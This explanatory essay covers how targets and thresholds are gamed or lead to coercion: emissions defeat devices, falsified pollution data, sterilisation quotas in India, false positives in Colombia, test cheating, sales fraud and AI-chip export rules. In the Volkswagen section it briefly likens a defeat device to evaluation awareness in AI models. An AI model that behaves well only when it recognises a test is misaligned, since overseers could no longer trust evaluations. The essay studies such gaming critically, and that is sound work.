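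A search for bunching would be a poor way to detect schools focusing their teaching on pupils near the pass mark. Some extra pupils might score just above the mark, but they would have done so by learning more. Researchers have to compare the progress of pupils who started at different levels. A simple partial remedy is to reward progress at every level, as the bonus scheme in Andhra Pradesh did.

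### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

From 2000, major Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". Local governments reported the readings themselves. From 2003, a city needed at least 80% blue sky days in a year to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%. The central government also considered the index when evaluating local governments' performance. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* reports a discontinuity at 100 in the index values from 37 large cities, which was larger after 2003.

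Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined reports of PM10, the particles small enough to inhale, from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities had a suspicious break at the blue-sky limit. The break alone doesn't prove that they lied, because a city that expected an index of 105 could have closed some factories for the day and brought it down to 98. That would leave a similar break, but the air would be cleaner. Ghanem and Zhang therefore also checked when the odd readings occurred, and found that they tended to be on days when they were hardest to detect. Officials who were really cleaning the air would have had no reason to choose those days.

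The amount of manipulation was smaller than the number of suspicious cities might suggest. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated annual manipulation in 111 cities. They found that manipulation accounted for an estimated 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year. Most reported blue-sky days were therefore probably genuine, but even a few false ones could decide whether a city reached 80%.

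In 2012 the central government announced a network of automatic monitors. *E vs G* explains that these send readings directly to the central government and the public in real time, so local officials can no longer report only the cleaner days or hours. Cities switched to the monitors on different dates, which provides another way to detect manipulation. The air at a station is unlikely to get much dirtier on the exact day the station becomes automatic, so a sudden rise in reported pollution suggests that earlier reports were too low. Data from 654 stations in 123 cities show strong evidence of such under-reporting. This comparison can also detect false readings far from the blue-sky limit, which a search for bunching would miss.

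Automation made air-quality data harder to edit, but officials could still tamper with the air entering the detectors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the detectors' pipes. The detectors still measured correctly, but the yarn had filtered the air that reached them.

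### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen went further and built the manipulation into its cars. US regulators certified cars in a laboratory, using a fixed procedure that any manufacturer could study. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the regulators' violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

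When the inputs matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal limit. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), calls the software a "defeat device", which the Clean Air Act prohibits. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States might be affected.

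The car met the standard on the test stand, so nobody had to falsify a laboratory result, and an auditor who repeated the official test would have got the same answer. This made the manipulation harder to detect than in Gujarat, where a second reading at the same chimney was enough to expose a false report. Evaluation awareness in an AI model could create the same difficulty.

The software came to light because researchers measured the cars' emissions outside the certification tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found that emissions in use were higher than they should have been. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars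 had a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* shows that the affected cars dated back to the 2009 model year.

European carmakers also got better fuel-use results in official tests than drivers got on the road. The test left manufacturers a lot of leeway, and much of the gap didn't require anything like a defeat device. In 2007 the European Union announced that average emissions from new cars would have to fall to 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Mathias Reynaert, an economist who has studied the gap, told the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases that it was about 10% in 2004, which he considered normal, and later grew to about 40%.

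A gap of that size can cancel most of an apparent improvement. Suppose one car is officially rated at 160 grams but emits 10% more on the road, or 176 grams. A later model is rated at 120 grams but emits 40% more, or 168 grams. The rating has fallen by 25%, but real emissions have fallen by less than 5%.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel consumption ratings with their consumption on the road and found what they call startling increases in gaming. The gap between the two grew as the ratings came to determine standards and taxes, which supports their explanation. Changes in traffic or driving habits could account for some of the growth, but they would have had to be very large. ICCT (2017) also found growing gaps in other large car markets, though the increase in Japan was comparatively small.

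A car buyer who trusts a gamed fuel-economy rating spends more on fuel than expected. But gaming is cheaper for the manufacturer than building a more efficient car, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained on balance over a wide range of assumptions, even when they believed the ratings. The harm then falls on everyone affected by the extra carbon dioxide, which the rule was meant to prevent. Customers may not complain about this kind of gaming, so a regulator can't rely on them to reveal it.

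### When the spike is missing or innocent

A spike reveals only behaviour that changes abruptly at the threshold. If a lenient teacher adds three points to every paper, the whole distribution moves up and stays smooth. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate such general leniency from students' real ability, so their 44% measures only the additional manipulation near the pass marks. A carmaker that lowers the ratings of all its models by a similar proportion would also leave no spike. A smooth distribution is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and it becomes weaker as people learn more about how investigators look for spikes.

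A spike may also have an innocent cause. Engineers often design a product to meet a limit with little to spare, so results cluster just inside it even if every measurement is accurate. To distinguish this from falsification, researchers need to know who could control the result and how precisely. The New York evidence is unusually convincing because markers, unlike students, could aim for exactly 65.

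Even where manipulation is certain, bunching shows only roughly how many scores were manipulated. If 300 students have exactly 65 and the curve predicts 100, about 200 of those scores were manipulated, but the distribution doesn't show which ones. A regulator could use that estimate to change the marking rules, as New York did, but would need something like Chicago's retests to punish a particular teacher.

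The second measurement also has to suit the kind of manipulation suspected. If records may be false, an investigator can repeat the same test under supervision. If a school may be concentrating on pupils near the pass mark, repeating the test would only confirm its results, and the useful evidence is the progress of its weakest pupils. A product designed to pass a particular test will pass it again, so the investigator has to change the test conditions, preferably in ways the manufacturer can't predict.

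## Inquiries and case records: when targets led to coercion

The methods that researchers applied to exam scores and air-quality reports can detect altered numbers, but not whether people used force to produce an accurate one. In 1976–77 Indian officials reported almost twice as many sterilisations as the central government had asked for, and most of those operations probably took place. Many details of how officials had obtained them came out only after the government lost power, when patients, doctors and officials testified to a commission of inquiry.

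### India's sterilisation campaign

India's government had promoted birth control since 1951 and had given the states family-planning targets since the mid-1960s. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency that lasted 21 months, during which her government jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay held no government post but made family planning one of his causes. In April 1976 the central government announced that states could make sterilisation compulsory if they thought it necessary.

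India's central government set a target of 2,485,000 sterilisations for 1975–76, and the states reported 2,624,755, about 6% more. For 1976–77 it set a target of 4,255,500, and the states reported 8,132,209, 91% more. These figures appear in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a reply to a parliamentary question, which took them from the final report of the Shah Commission (1978). The next government had set up the commission as an inquiry under a retired chief justice. The commission received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

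The figures for complaints and deaths include only those reported to the commission, so the true numbers may well be higher. Nobody knows how many of the eight million patients agreed freely. A member of parliament had asked whether government records separate voluntary from coerced operations, but the ministry's reply gave no such breakdown.

States under the same central government had very different results in 1976–77:

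| State or territory | Central target | Reported operations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 31,000 | 15,794 | 51% |

Many Indian chief ministers, who head the state governments, went far beyond their targets, even though the ratchet effect gives officials a reason to stop just above them. In *Gender and Power*, Scott cites letters in which the central government congratulated states that had passed their targets and urged them to continue. A Reuters dispatch of the time called the targets "something of a national game" in which states competed. Some chief ministers were also threatened with replacement if they didn't deliver. A chief minister in that position probably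 cared more about this month's ranking than next year's target.

### How the quota reached the patient

The central government calculated each state's target with a formula that included population, female literacy and past performance. Many state leaders then raised their targets to please Sanjay Gandhi, according to *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a conference paper based largely on the Shah Commission's reports. The states didn't have enough health workers to meet these targets, so they brought in staff from every department and introduced punishments for those who missed their quotas.

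According to Prasad (2022), in *Impact of Forced Sterilization on Female Labor Market Outcomes*, chief ministers then passed targets to district collectors, who ran each district. Below them, health workers and often teachers had to find people to sterilise, as did tax collectors and police officers in some states. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) reports that these workers often had weekly targets and could lose their pay or jobs if they missed them.

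To meet a quota, a teacher had to find someone who was willing to have a vasectomy or who would lose too much by refusing. The government had long paid people to accept sterilisation, and in 1976 it raised the payment to 150 rupees for a person with two children. State governments also began to require a sterilisation certificate for housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care. Scott quotes a deputy minister's list of what people could lose, which included maternity leave, loans, land and school allowances. Poor families often couldn't ignore these penalties, though a family with savings and a private doctor could ignore most of them.

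In Delhi, the city government ordered municipal hospitals to charge patients with more than two children unless the patient or their spouse had a sterilisation certificate. An extract that Scroll.in published from *For Reasons of State*, a 1977 book by the journalists John Dayal and Ajoy Bose, describes the effects at one hospital. Staff who would get no salary if they missed their quota set up a table in the car park and approached people queuing for treatment. They told a feverish widower over 55 that he had to agree to be sterilised before he could get medicine. A senior doctor intervened and treated him for free. The book presents this as a scene with dialogue, so the wording may not be exact, but it quotes the municipal order that imposed the charges.

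The rules excluded unmarried people, people over 55 and people with fewer than two children. When doctors tried to apply these rules, officials with quotas to fill resisted. One doctor told the Shah Commission that these officials "habitually brushed aside objections raised by doctors".

Some officials used physical force. Around 800 villagers in Uttawar, in Haryana, had refused to cooperate with the programme. In response, officials cut off the electricity and registered false firearms cases against villagers. Armed police then raided the village and took 180 people to family planning centres for vasectomies. One man testified that a doctor had refused to operate on him because he had only one child, but then operated under pressure from the police. The commission concluded that officials had planned the raid in response to the villagers' refusal. Scott cites Davidson Gwatkin, who argued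 in a 1979 article that this case was extreme but not isolated.

### Eight million operations and no visible fall in births

The number of sterilisations was a poor proxy for births prevented. An operation on a 70-year-old widower counted as much as one on a young father of four. Haryana refused to exempt government employees whose spouses already used contraception, although sterilising them would have prevented few births. About three-quarters of the operations were vasectomies, which are quicker and safer than female sterilisation and so made it easier to reach a high total.

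Sterilisation on this scale should still have reduced the birth rate, since Indian women had an average of 5.5 children in 1971. Pelras and Renk (2021), in *Sterilizations and immunization in India*, found that birth rates fell in every state between the early and late 1970s, but no faster in states that sterilised more people. Contraceptive use also fell slightly after the Emergency and then stagnated. In *India's Population Policy*, Ravi Gulhati, a World Bank economist writing in a personal capacity, called the coercive period a major setback for family planning.

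The campaign may also have made parents less willing to have their children vaccinated. Pelras and Renk tested this with a 1982 survey of rural households. They compared children born after April 1976 with older children of the same mother, and separately with older children in the same village. If vaccination fell more in states that had exceeded their sterilisation targets by a wider margin, the campaign was a likely cause.

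Pelras and Renk estimate that when a state performed twice its target, later-born children were 14 percentage points less likely to have had any vaccine than if it had only met the target. About 75% of all children had been vaccinated. For the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which only 20% of children on average had received, the estimated drop was about 7 points. As a test, they repeated the analysis as if the campaign had happened six years earlier, and found no similar drop.

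The result for any vaccine is stronger than the result for the triple vaccine, where the difference between siblings could be due to chance. Both results depend on only 16 states. District-based estimates were smaller, although the available districts were mostly in states with less coercion. The published version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), also uses district figures and still reports a substantial decline in vaccination. Pelras and Renk's survey didn't ask about trust, but they attribute the decline to lost trust in health services, mainly because other explanations, such as cuts in supply, fit the evidence less well.

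Sur (2021), in *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy*, linked the campaign to low vaccination rates decades later. One of his methods used a state capital's distance from Delhi to predict how severe the campaign was there. Pelras and Renk agree with the direction of his findings but doubt that this method can establish causation, because northern and southern India differ in many other ways that could affect vaccination.

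Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, examined crime in 199 districts from 1972 to 2013. They divided the districts by how sharply sterilisation rose in 1976–77 and compared crime rates before and after. Murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33% in the high-coercion districts relative to the others, while property crime showed no similar increase. The murder figure is more reliable, because reported rapes could have risen partly because women became more willing to report them. Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men and hardened attitudes towards women, and that these effects passed to the next generation. They found no sign that the campaign had reduced fertility.

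Their study has only four years of crime data from before the campaign and almost four decades from after it. The two groups of districts followed similar trends in those four years, but something unrelated could have affected them differently later. The increase in murders soon after 1976 is therefore easier to link to the campaign than the differences that remained in the 2000s.

These studies assume that the official sterilisation figures are roughly right. Singh and Vincent acknowledge that officials had reason to inflate the figures, but think the inflation was limited. They compared two sets of figures, which agreed closely. However, if both sets came from the same local reports, they would agree even if some of the reported operations never happened.

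### Sterilisation targets after 1977

Indira Gandhi called an election in January 1977, and the sterilisation campaign stopped abruptly. Her party lost power in March, with most of its losses in areas where the campaign had been aggressive. She returned to office in 1980, and her government withdrew the Shah Commission's report from circulation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt*. Parliament had set up special courts to try cases from the Emergency, but the Supreme Court found they had no legal basis, and no trials followed.

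Targets continued after the Emergency ended. The next government still wanted fewer births, and in 1978 the Planning Commission appointed a working group to suggest how to lower the fertility rate. Its *Report of the Working Group on Population Policy* came out in 1980. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (1988) still described sterilisation as the government's main means of meeting its family planning targets, and by then most of the patients were women.

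The central government formally abolished its targets for particular methods in 1996. Prasad notes that lower levels of government took over decisions about targets, but the basic system remained largely in place. In 2014 a surgeon at a camp in Chhattisgarh operated on 83 women in six hours, and more than ten of them died. SLIC's *Mistreatment and Coercion Unethical Sterilization in India* (2018), a legal-aid organisation's report, still listed targets among the programme's violations. It includes the judgment in *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* (2016), in which the Supreme Court told the government to end mass sterilisation camps within three years. The court left it to the "good sense" of each state not to set informal targets.

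In February 2020 health officials in Madhya Pradesh threatened to withhold pay from male health workers who hadn't brought in at least one man for sterilisation. The state withdrew the order within days, after critics compared it to the Emergency. The quota was far smaller than those of 1976, but the threat to withhold pay was the same. This time, newspapers and opposition politicians could object before the order had much effect.

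### Body counts in Colombia

Colombia's army had long judged its units partly by the number of guerrillas they killed. The pressure for kills grew after Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002. Soldiers could earn leave, medals and promotion for kills, while commanders with low body counts risked their careers. In 2005 a defence ministry directive set out cash rewards for killing or capturing members of armed groups.

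Some units murdered civilians, mostly poor young men, and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Soldiers often dressed the bodies in combat clothing and put weapons beside them. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The practice became a national scandal in 2008, when families from Soacha, a poor town next to Bogotá, learned that soldiers had reported their missing sons as combat deaths hundreds of kilometres away. Recruiters had lured the men there with offers of work.

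The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created by the 2016 peace agreement, announced in 2021 that there had been at least 6,402 such victims between 2002 and 2008. It had compared lists from prosecutors, official agencies and victims' organisations, and also took confessions from soldiers. Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator who visited in 2009, found no evidence that the killings were official government policy, but concluded that they were too numerous and widespread to be the work of a few bad soldiers.

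Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, asked why some places had more of these killings than others. They compared municipalities before and after the incentives became stronger. The killings increased more where local courts were weak and where more of the brigades were under colonels, who had more to gain from promotion than generals did. They found no discernible improvement in security, and local courts became less effective. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the army presumably didn't post colonels at random. Still, one wouldn't expect this local pattern if only the national leadership were to blame.

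### Test scores in Atlanta

The school district in Atlanta, Georgia, set each school annual targets for the share of pupils reaching certain levels on state tests. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, told principals that she would replace them if they did not meet their targets within three years. Staff at successful schools received bonuses. The targets rose each year, so a school that cheated to meet one had to cheat again, or improve very quickly, to meet the next.

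In 2011 special investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 people confessed. The inquiry started from scanner data showing classrooms where far more answers than usual had been changed from wrong to right. The investigators then conducted over 2,000 interviews and learned how the answers had been changed.

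In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt had identified suspicious classrooms but mostly couldn't tell whether anyone had pressured the teachers. In Atlanta, teachers told the investigators that some principals had organised the cheating and threatened staff who wouldn't take part. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her pupils' scores were low. At another school, teachers took answer sheets to a colleague's house and spent a weekend correcting the pupils' answers. The investigators concluded that pressure to meet the targets was the main motive and that fear of retaliation had kept staff quiet.

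Pupils also suffered, because a child with a falsely high score could miss out on extra help. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering. Hall had denied any part in the cheating and died before standing trial.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted each customer to use as many of its products as possible. It set sales quotas for branches and their staff, and managers at many branches checked progress daily. Employees who repeatedly fell short could lose their jobs. To meet the quotas, some employees opened accounts or ordered cards for customers who hadn't asked for them. Others persuaded customers to accept products they didn't need.

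The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure at Wells Fargo in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices. It later raised its estimate of potentially unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million. That figure comes from a search for suspicious patterns in account data, so it probably includes some accounts that customers wanted.

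Wells Fargo's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in 2017. They found that managers called some sales plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them, and that misconduct tended to increase when the goals became harder to reach. Senior managers had nevertheless blamed dishonest individuals and dismissed them, while leaving the quotas largely in place. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle with federal authorities and admitted that unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

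### Power over the people affected

| | India | Colombia | Atlanta | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff risked or gained | Pay and jobs | Rewards and promotion | Jobs, bonuses and humiliation | Jobs and bonuses |
| Could they meet the target honestly? | Perhaps the central target, but not the inflated local ones | Depended on finding enemy fighters | Often not, as targets rose | Often not; managers expected half of the regions to fail |
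| Power over those affected | Control of food, medical care and police | Armed force | Control of pupils' answer sheets | Access to customers' details |
| Chance to refuse or complain | Very small until the election | Small where courts were weak | Retaliation inside the district; press and state outside it | Some retaliation inside the bank; press, courts and regulators outside it |

The power staff had over other people explains the differences in harm between these cases better than the penalties they faced do. Indian teachers, Atlanta principals and bank clerks could all lose their jobs, but the worst acts were in Colombia, where soldiers often stood to gain a reward more than to avoid a punishment. Bank clerks could misuse customers' details, while Indian officials could withhold food and Colombian soldiers could shoot people.

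Feasibility also seems to matter, because people who can't reach a target honestly must fail, cheat or force someone else to deliver. In India, however, officials kept coercing people after their states had passed the central government's target, because they were by then responding to rivalry and praise instead. A modest official target therefore does little to prevent coercion if superiors keep asking for more.

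Complaints worked best when they went to someone outside the chain of command. In Atlanta and at Wells Fargo, staff who reported misconduct internally were sometimes punished for it. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire a manager who had been dismissed after reporting suspected fraud. Newspapers, courts and regulators took up the complaints in both cases, but only after the misconduct had gone on for years. The ability to leave a job also matters, and a safety tester at an AI company can probably find another one more easily than an Indian village teacher could in 1976.

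### Whether the leaders or the numbers were to blame

These cases can be read as the work of bad leaders who happened to use numbers. The evidence for this is strong in India, where the central target by itself plainly didn't cause the coercion. The country had family-planning targets for about a decade before the Emergency and almost two decades after it, and nothing on this scale happened in those years. The central government lowered Haryana's target from 74,300 in 1975–76 to 52,000 in 1976–77, yet the number of operations there almost quadrupled. The campaign stopped before the end of the target year, once the government had to face voters.

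Sanjay Gandhi's influence doesn't explain everything either. The historian Rebecca Jane Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) that the campaign came from officials' established belief that population control was a precondition for ending poverty, and that the popular story of arbitrary excess leaves this out. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* quotes a similar argument that the Emergency as a whole had its roots in the state Indira Gandhi had inherited. By 1976 that state already had quotas, sterilisation camps and payments for patients and recruiters.

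The numbers also made it easier for leaders to apply pressure. A few people in Delhi couldn't watch thousands of local officials persuade villagers, but they could compare monthly totals and threaten whoever was behind. Each official could do the same to the people below. Superiors could get a hospital clerk to refuse medicine to a sick man without ordering it, by demanding a number, stopping the clerk's pay if it was too low, and not asking how the clerk had reached it.

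Atlanta and Wells Fargo show that targets can lead to threats and fraud outside dictatorships. They are less useful for separating the effect of targets from that of bad leadership, because the leaders who set the quotas also created the atmosphere of fear. The comparison of Colombian municipalities is better evidence, because all of them had the same president and defence ministry, but killings rose more where commanders had stronger career incentives and courts were weaker. Most plausibly, the incentives and the lack of checks each made the other's effects worse.

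### Inquiries study disasters

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so these cases can't show how often targets lead to coercion. Suppose 1,000 organisations use harsh targets and 10 of them end in scandal. An investigator who studied only those 10 would find harsh targets every time, even though 99% of the organisations using them had avoided scandal. Some of the other 990 might have hidden their misconduct better, and that misconduct wouldn't appear in inquiry records either.

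The testimony has its own biases. Staff who took part in wrongdoing have a reason to say they were following orders, and their superiors have a reason to blame a few dishonest employees, as Wells Fargo's managers did. The Shah Commission worked for a government that had just defeated Indira Gandhi. Its account of Uttawar is still fairly convincing because it relied on records of officials' meetings as well as on the victims, and medical staff confirmed that police had pressured a doctor. A single witness's account of what a superior wanted is weaker evidence.

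A partial solution is to look for places that faced the same target without the same result. Kerala and Jammu and Kashmir missed their sterilisation targets under the same national government as Haryana. The Atlanta investigators didn't find cheating at 12 of the 56 schools they examined, and most English hospitals with the four-hour target didn't fail patients as Stafford did. Few inquiries examine such places closely, because investigators go where the complaints are. It would be useful to know whether the Kerala officials who missed their target refused to force people or simply ran out of volunteers, and what happened to those officials afterwards.

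## Chip and compute thresholds: how regulated products changed

A manufacturer whose product exceeds a legal threshold can change the product, whereas an Indian official with a sterilisation quota could meet it only by finding people to sterilise. American limits on computer exports have given companies this option for over thirty years, and some have used it. More often, though, the limits have stopped working as intended because computers changed for reasons unrelated to the law.

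### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The US government restricted exports of supercomputers to keep foreign militaries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a certain level. It first set this level at 195 MTOPS, in 1991 according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem* and in 1992 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a research report for Congress. The government raised the level to 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996, under a policy that President Clinton had announced the previous October, the limits depended on the destination. For countries such as China, Russia and India, they rose as follows:

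| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept getting faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. The slowest of these had about 30 times the performance that the original legal definition of a supercomputer required.

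Raising the limit could account for faster machines, but not for *clusters*, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem. The limit applied to each machine separately. Under a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, a buyer could import ten 7,000-MTOPS computers without a licence and link them into a system with a theoretical performance of 70,000 MTOPS. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, called the controls ineffective for this reason. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. An Indian computing centre that the Commerce Department considered a weapons-proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

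The Clinton administration came to the same conclusion in its last weeks. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) says there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that would deal with clusters and market growth. The administration wanted to remove most of the controls, but a 1997 law required the use of MTOPS, so it raised the limit to 85,000 instead. In a press briefing, the White House (2001) explained that people with fairly little skill could reach this level by networking computers that needed no licence.

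Officials could change the threshold much more easily than the unit it was measured in. In 1995, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) a poor basis for export controls, but the government didn't replace it until 2006.

The limit probably still made some military work harder despite clusters, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) cites a Defense Department analysis which found that clusters were less capable than stand-alone supercomputers. GAO also warned that the increase to 190,000 would let countries of concern buy machines that they had had difficulty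 building.

GAO's second report also found a weakness in how the government updated the limit. The administration justified the 190,000 figure by predicting that ten companies would be selling computers of about that power by early 2002, but in May 2002 only one of them was. The prediction had come from the industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they hadn't done a formal study because the industry had made its case informally. Regular updates can keep a threshold useful, but they also give companies more chances to argue for a weaker one.

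Clusters spread because they were cheap, and most people who built them weren't trying to avoid export controls. One of GAO's examples was at Clemson University in South Carolina, which could buy any American computer. Some buyers did evade the rules deliberately. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirements and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. A better unit of measurement wouldn't have prevented that, because it was a failure of enforcement.

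### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its main rule covered only chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second was an *interconnect* speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, made by the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, had a processing performance of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

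Since a chip had to reach both limits, Nvidia could avoid the rule by keeping its chips below either one. It made the A800, a version of the A100, and the H800, a version of the faster H100, both with an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It did not change their processing performance as the rule measured it.

The slower interconnect made large models harder to train, because companies train them on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But Chinese companies still trained advanced models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, after arranging the work to reduce communication delays between chips.

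BIS changed the rule in October 2023. It dropped interconnect speed, the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET lists three criteria in the new rule: a chip's total performance, its *performance density* (total performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) and whether the company designed or marketed it for data centres. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quotes BIS as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The A800 and H800 now needed a licence.

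BIS's summary says it added the density limit to "preempt future workarounds". A law firm's note, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, gives the example of combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip, which is much the same problem as clusters had posed. Suppose a company divides a chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into two equal chips. Each half scores 2,400, well below the main limit, but its density is still 6, above the limit of 5.92, so it needs a licence.

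The rule also created a band of slightly weaker chips that exporters could sell to China after notifying BIS. In the notch model, this replaced one large jump in the burden with two smaller ones. Part of the band began at a total performance of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was rated at 2,368, 1.3% lower.

The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it had faster memory and the same interconnect speed, neither of which the rule limited. Memory speed is especially important for running a trained model, so the H20 was much better for that than for training.

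Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". But the government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, more than a year after Nvidia started selling it. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or interconnect speed.

In July 2025 the government changed direction and told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25% share. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

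| Date | What the government measured | Chip | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance and interconnect speed | A800 and H800 | Nvidia lowered interconnect speed |
| October 2023 | Total performance and performance density | H20 | Nvidia lowered total performance |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and interconnect speed | H20 | The government required a licence, then agreed to grant licences |
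| January 2026 | Total performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second | H200 | The government relaxed its policy |

Nvidia didn't have to redesign the H200, because the government had relaxed the limit. The chip's total performance is about 15,800, over three times the main 2023 limit. Those who set a threshold can weaken it more than any redesign would, and they may do so for reasons that have little to do with its original purpose, such as revenue or trade.

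It is debatable whether Nvidia was gaming the rules. The company acted openly, and selling a chip below a published limit is much like driving at 54 in a 55 mph zone. The answer depends on how much of the danger the redesign removed. The A800 and H800 lost little of their value for training, so they largely defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule. The H20 lost most of its processing power, so the 2023 rule achieved part of its purpose even though Nvidia had designed the chip to escape it.

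### The case for counting training operations

Chip rules limit what a company can sell, whereas the European and Californian thresholds attach safety duties to a model based on the total amount of computing that goes into it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators favour computing power over data or algorithms: it is quantifiable, it is detectable because large training runs need a lot of equipment and electricity, and it is excludable because governments can restrict access to the best chips.

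A developer can also estimate the number before training begins. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The equipment provides a second estimate. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 65 days, the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with the developer's chip records could use one estimate to check the other. By contrast, nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists.

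Training compute is easier to verify than most alternatives, but governments still rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari notes that none of the EU, the UK or the US has set up an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could help, since they show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover developers who own their data centres. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with about 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the activity. Electricity use can reveal a large computing job but can't by itself distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

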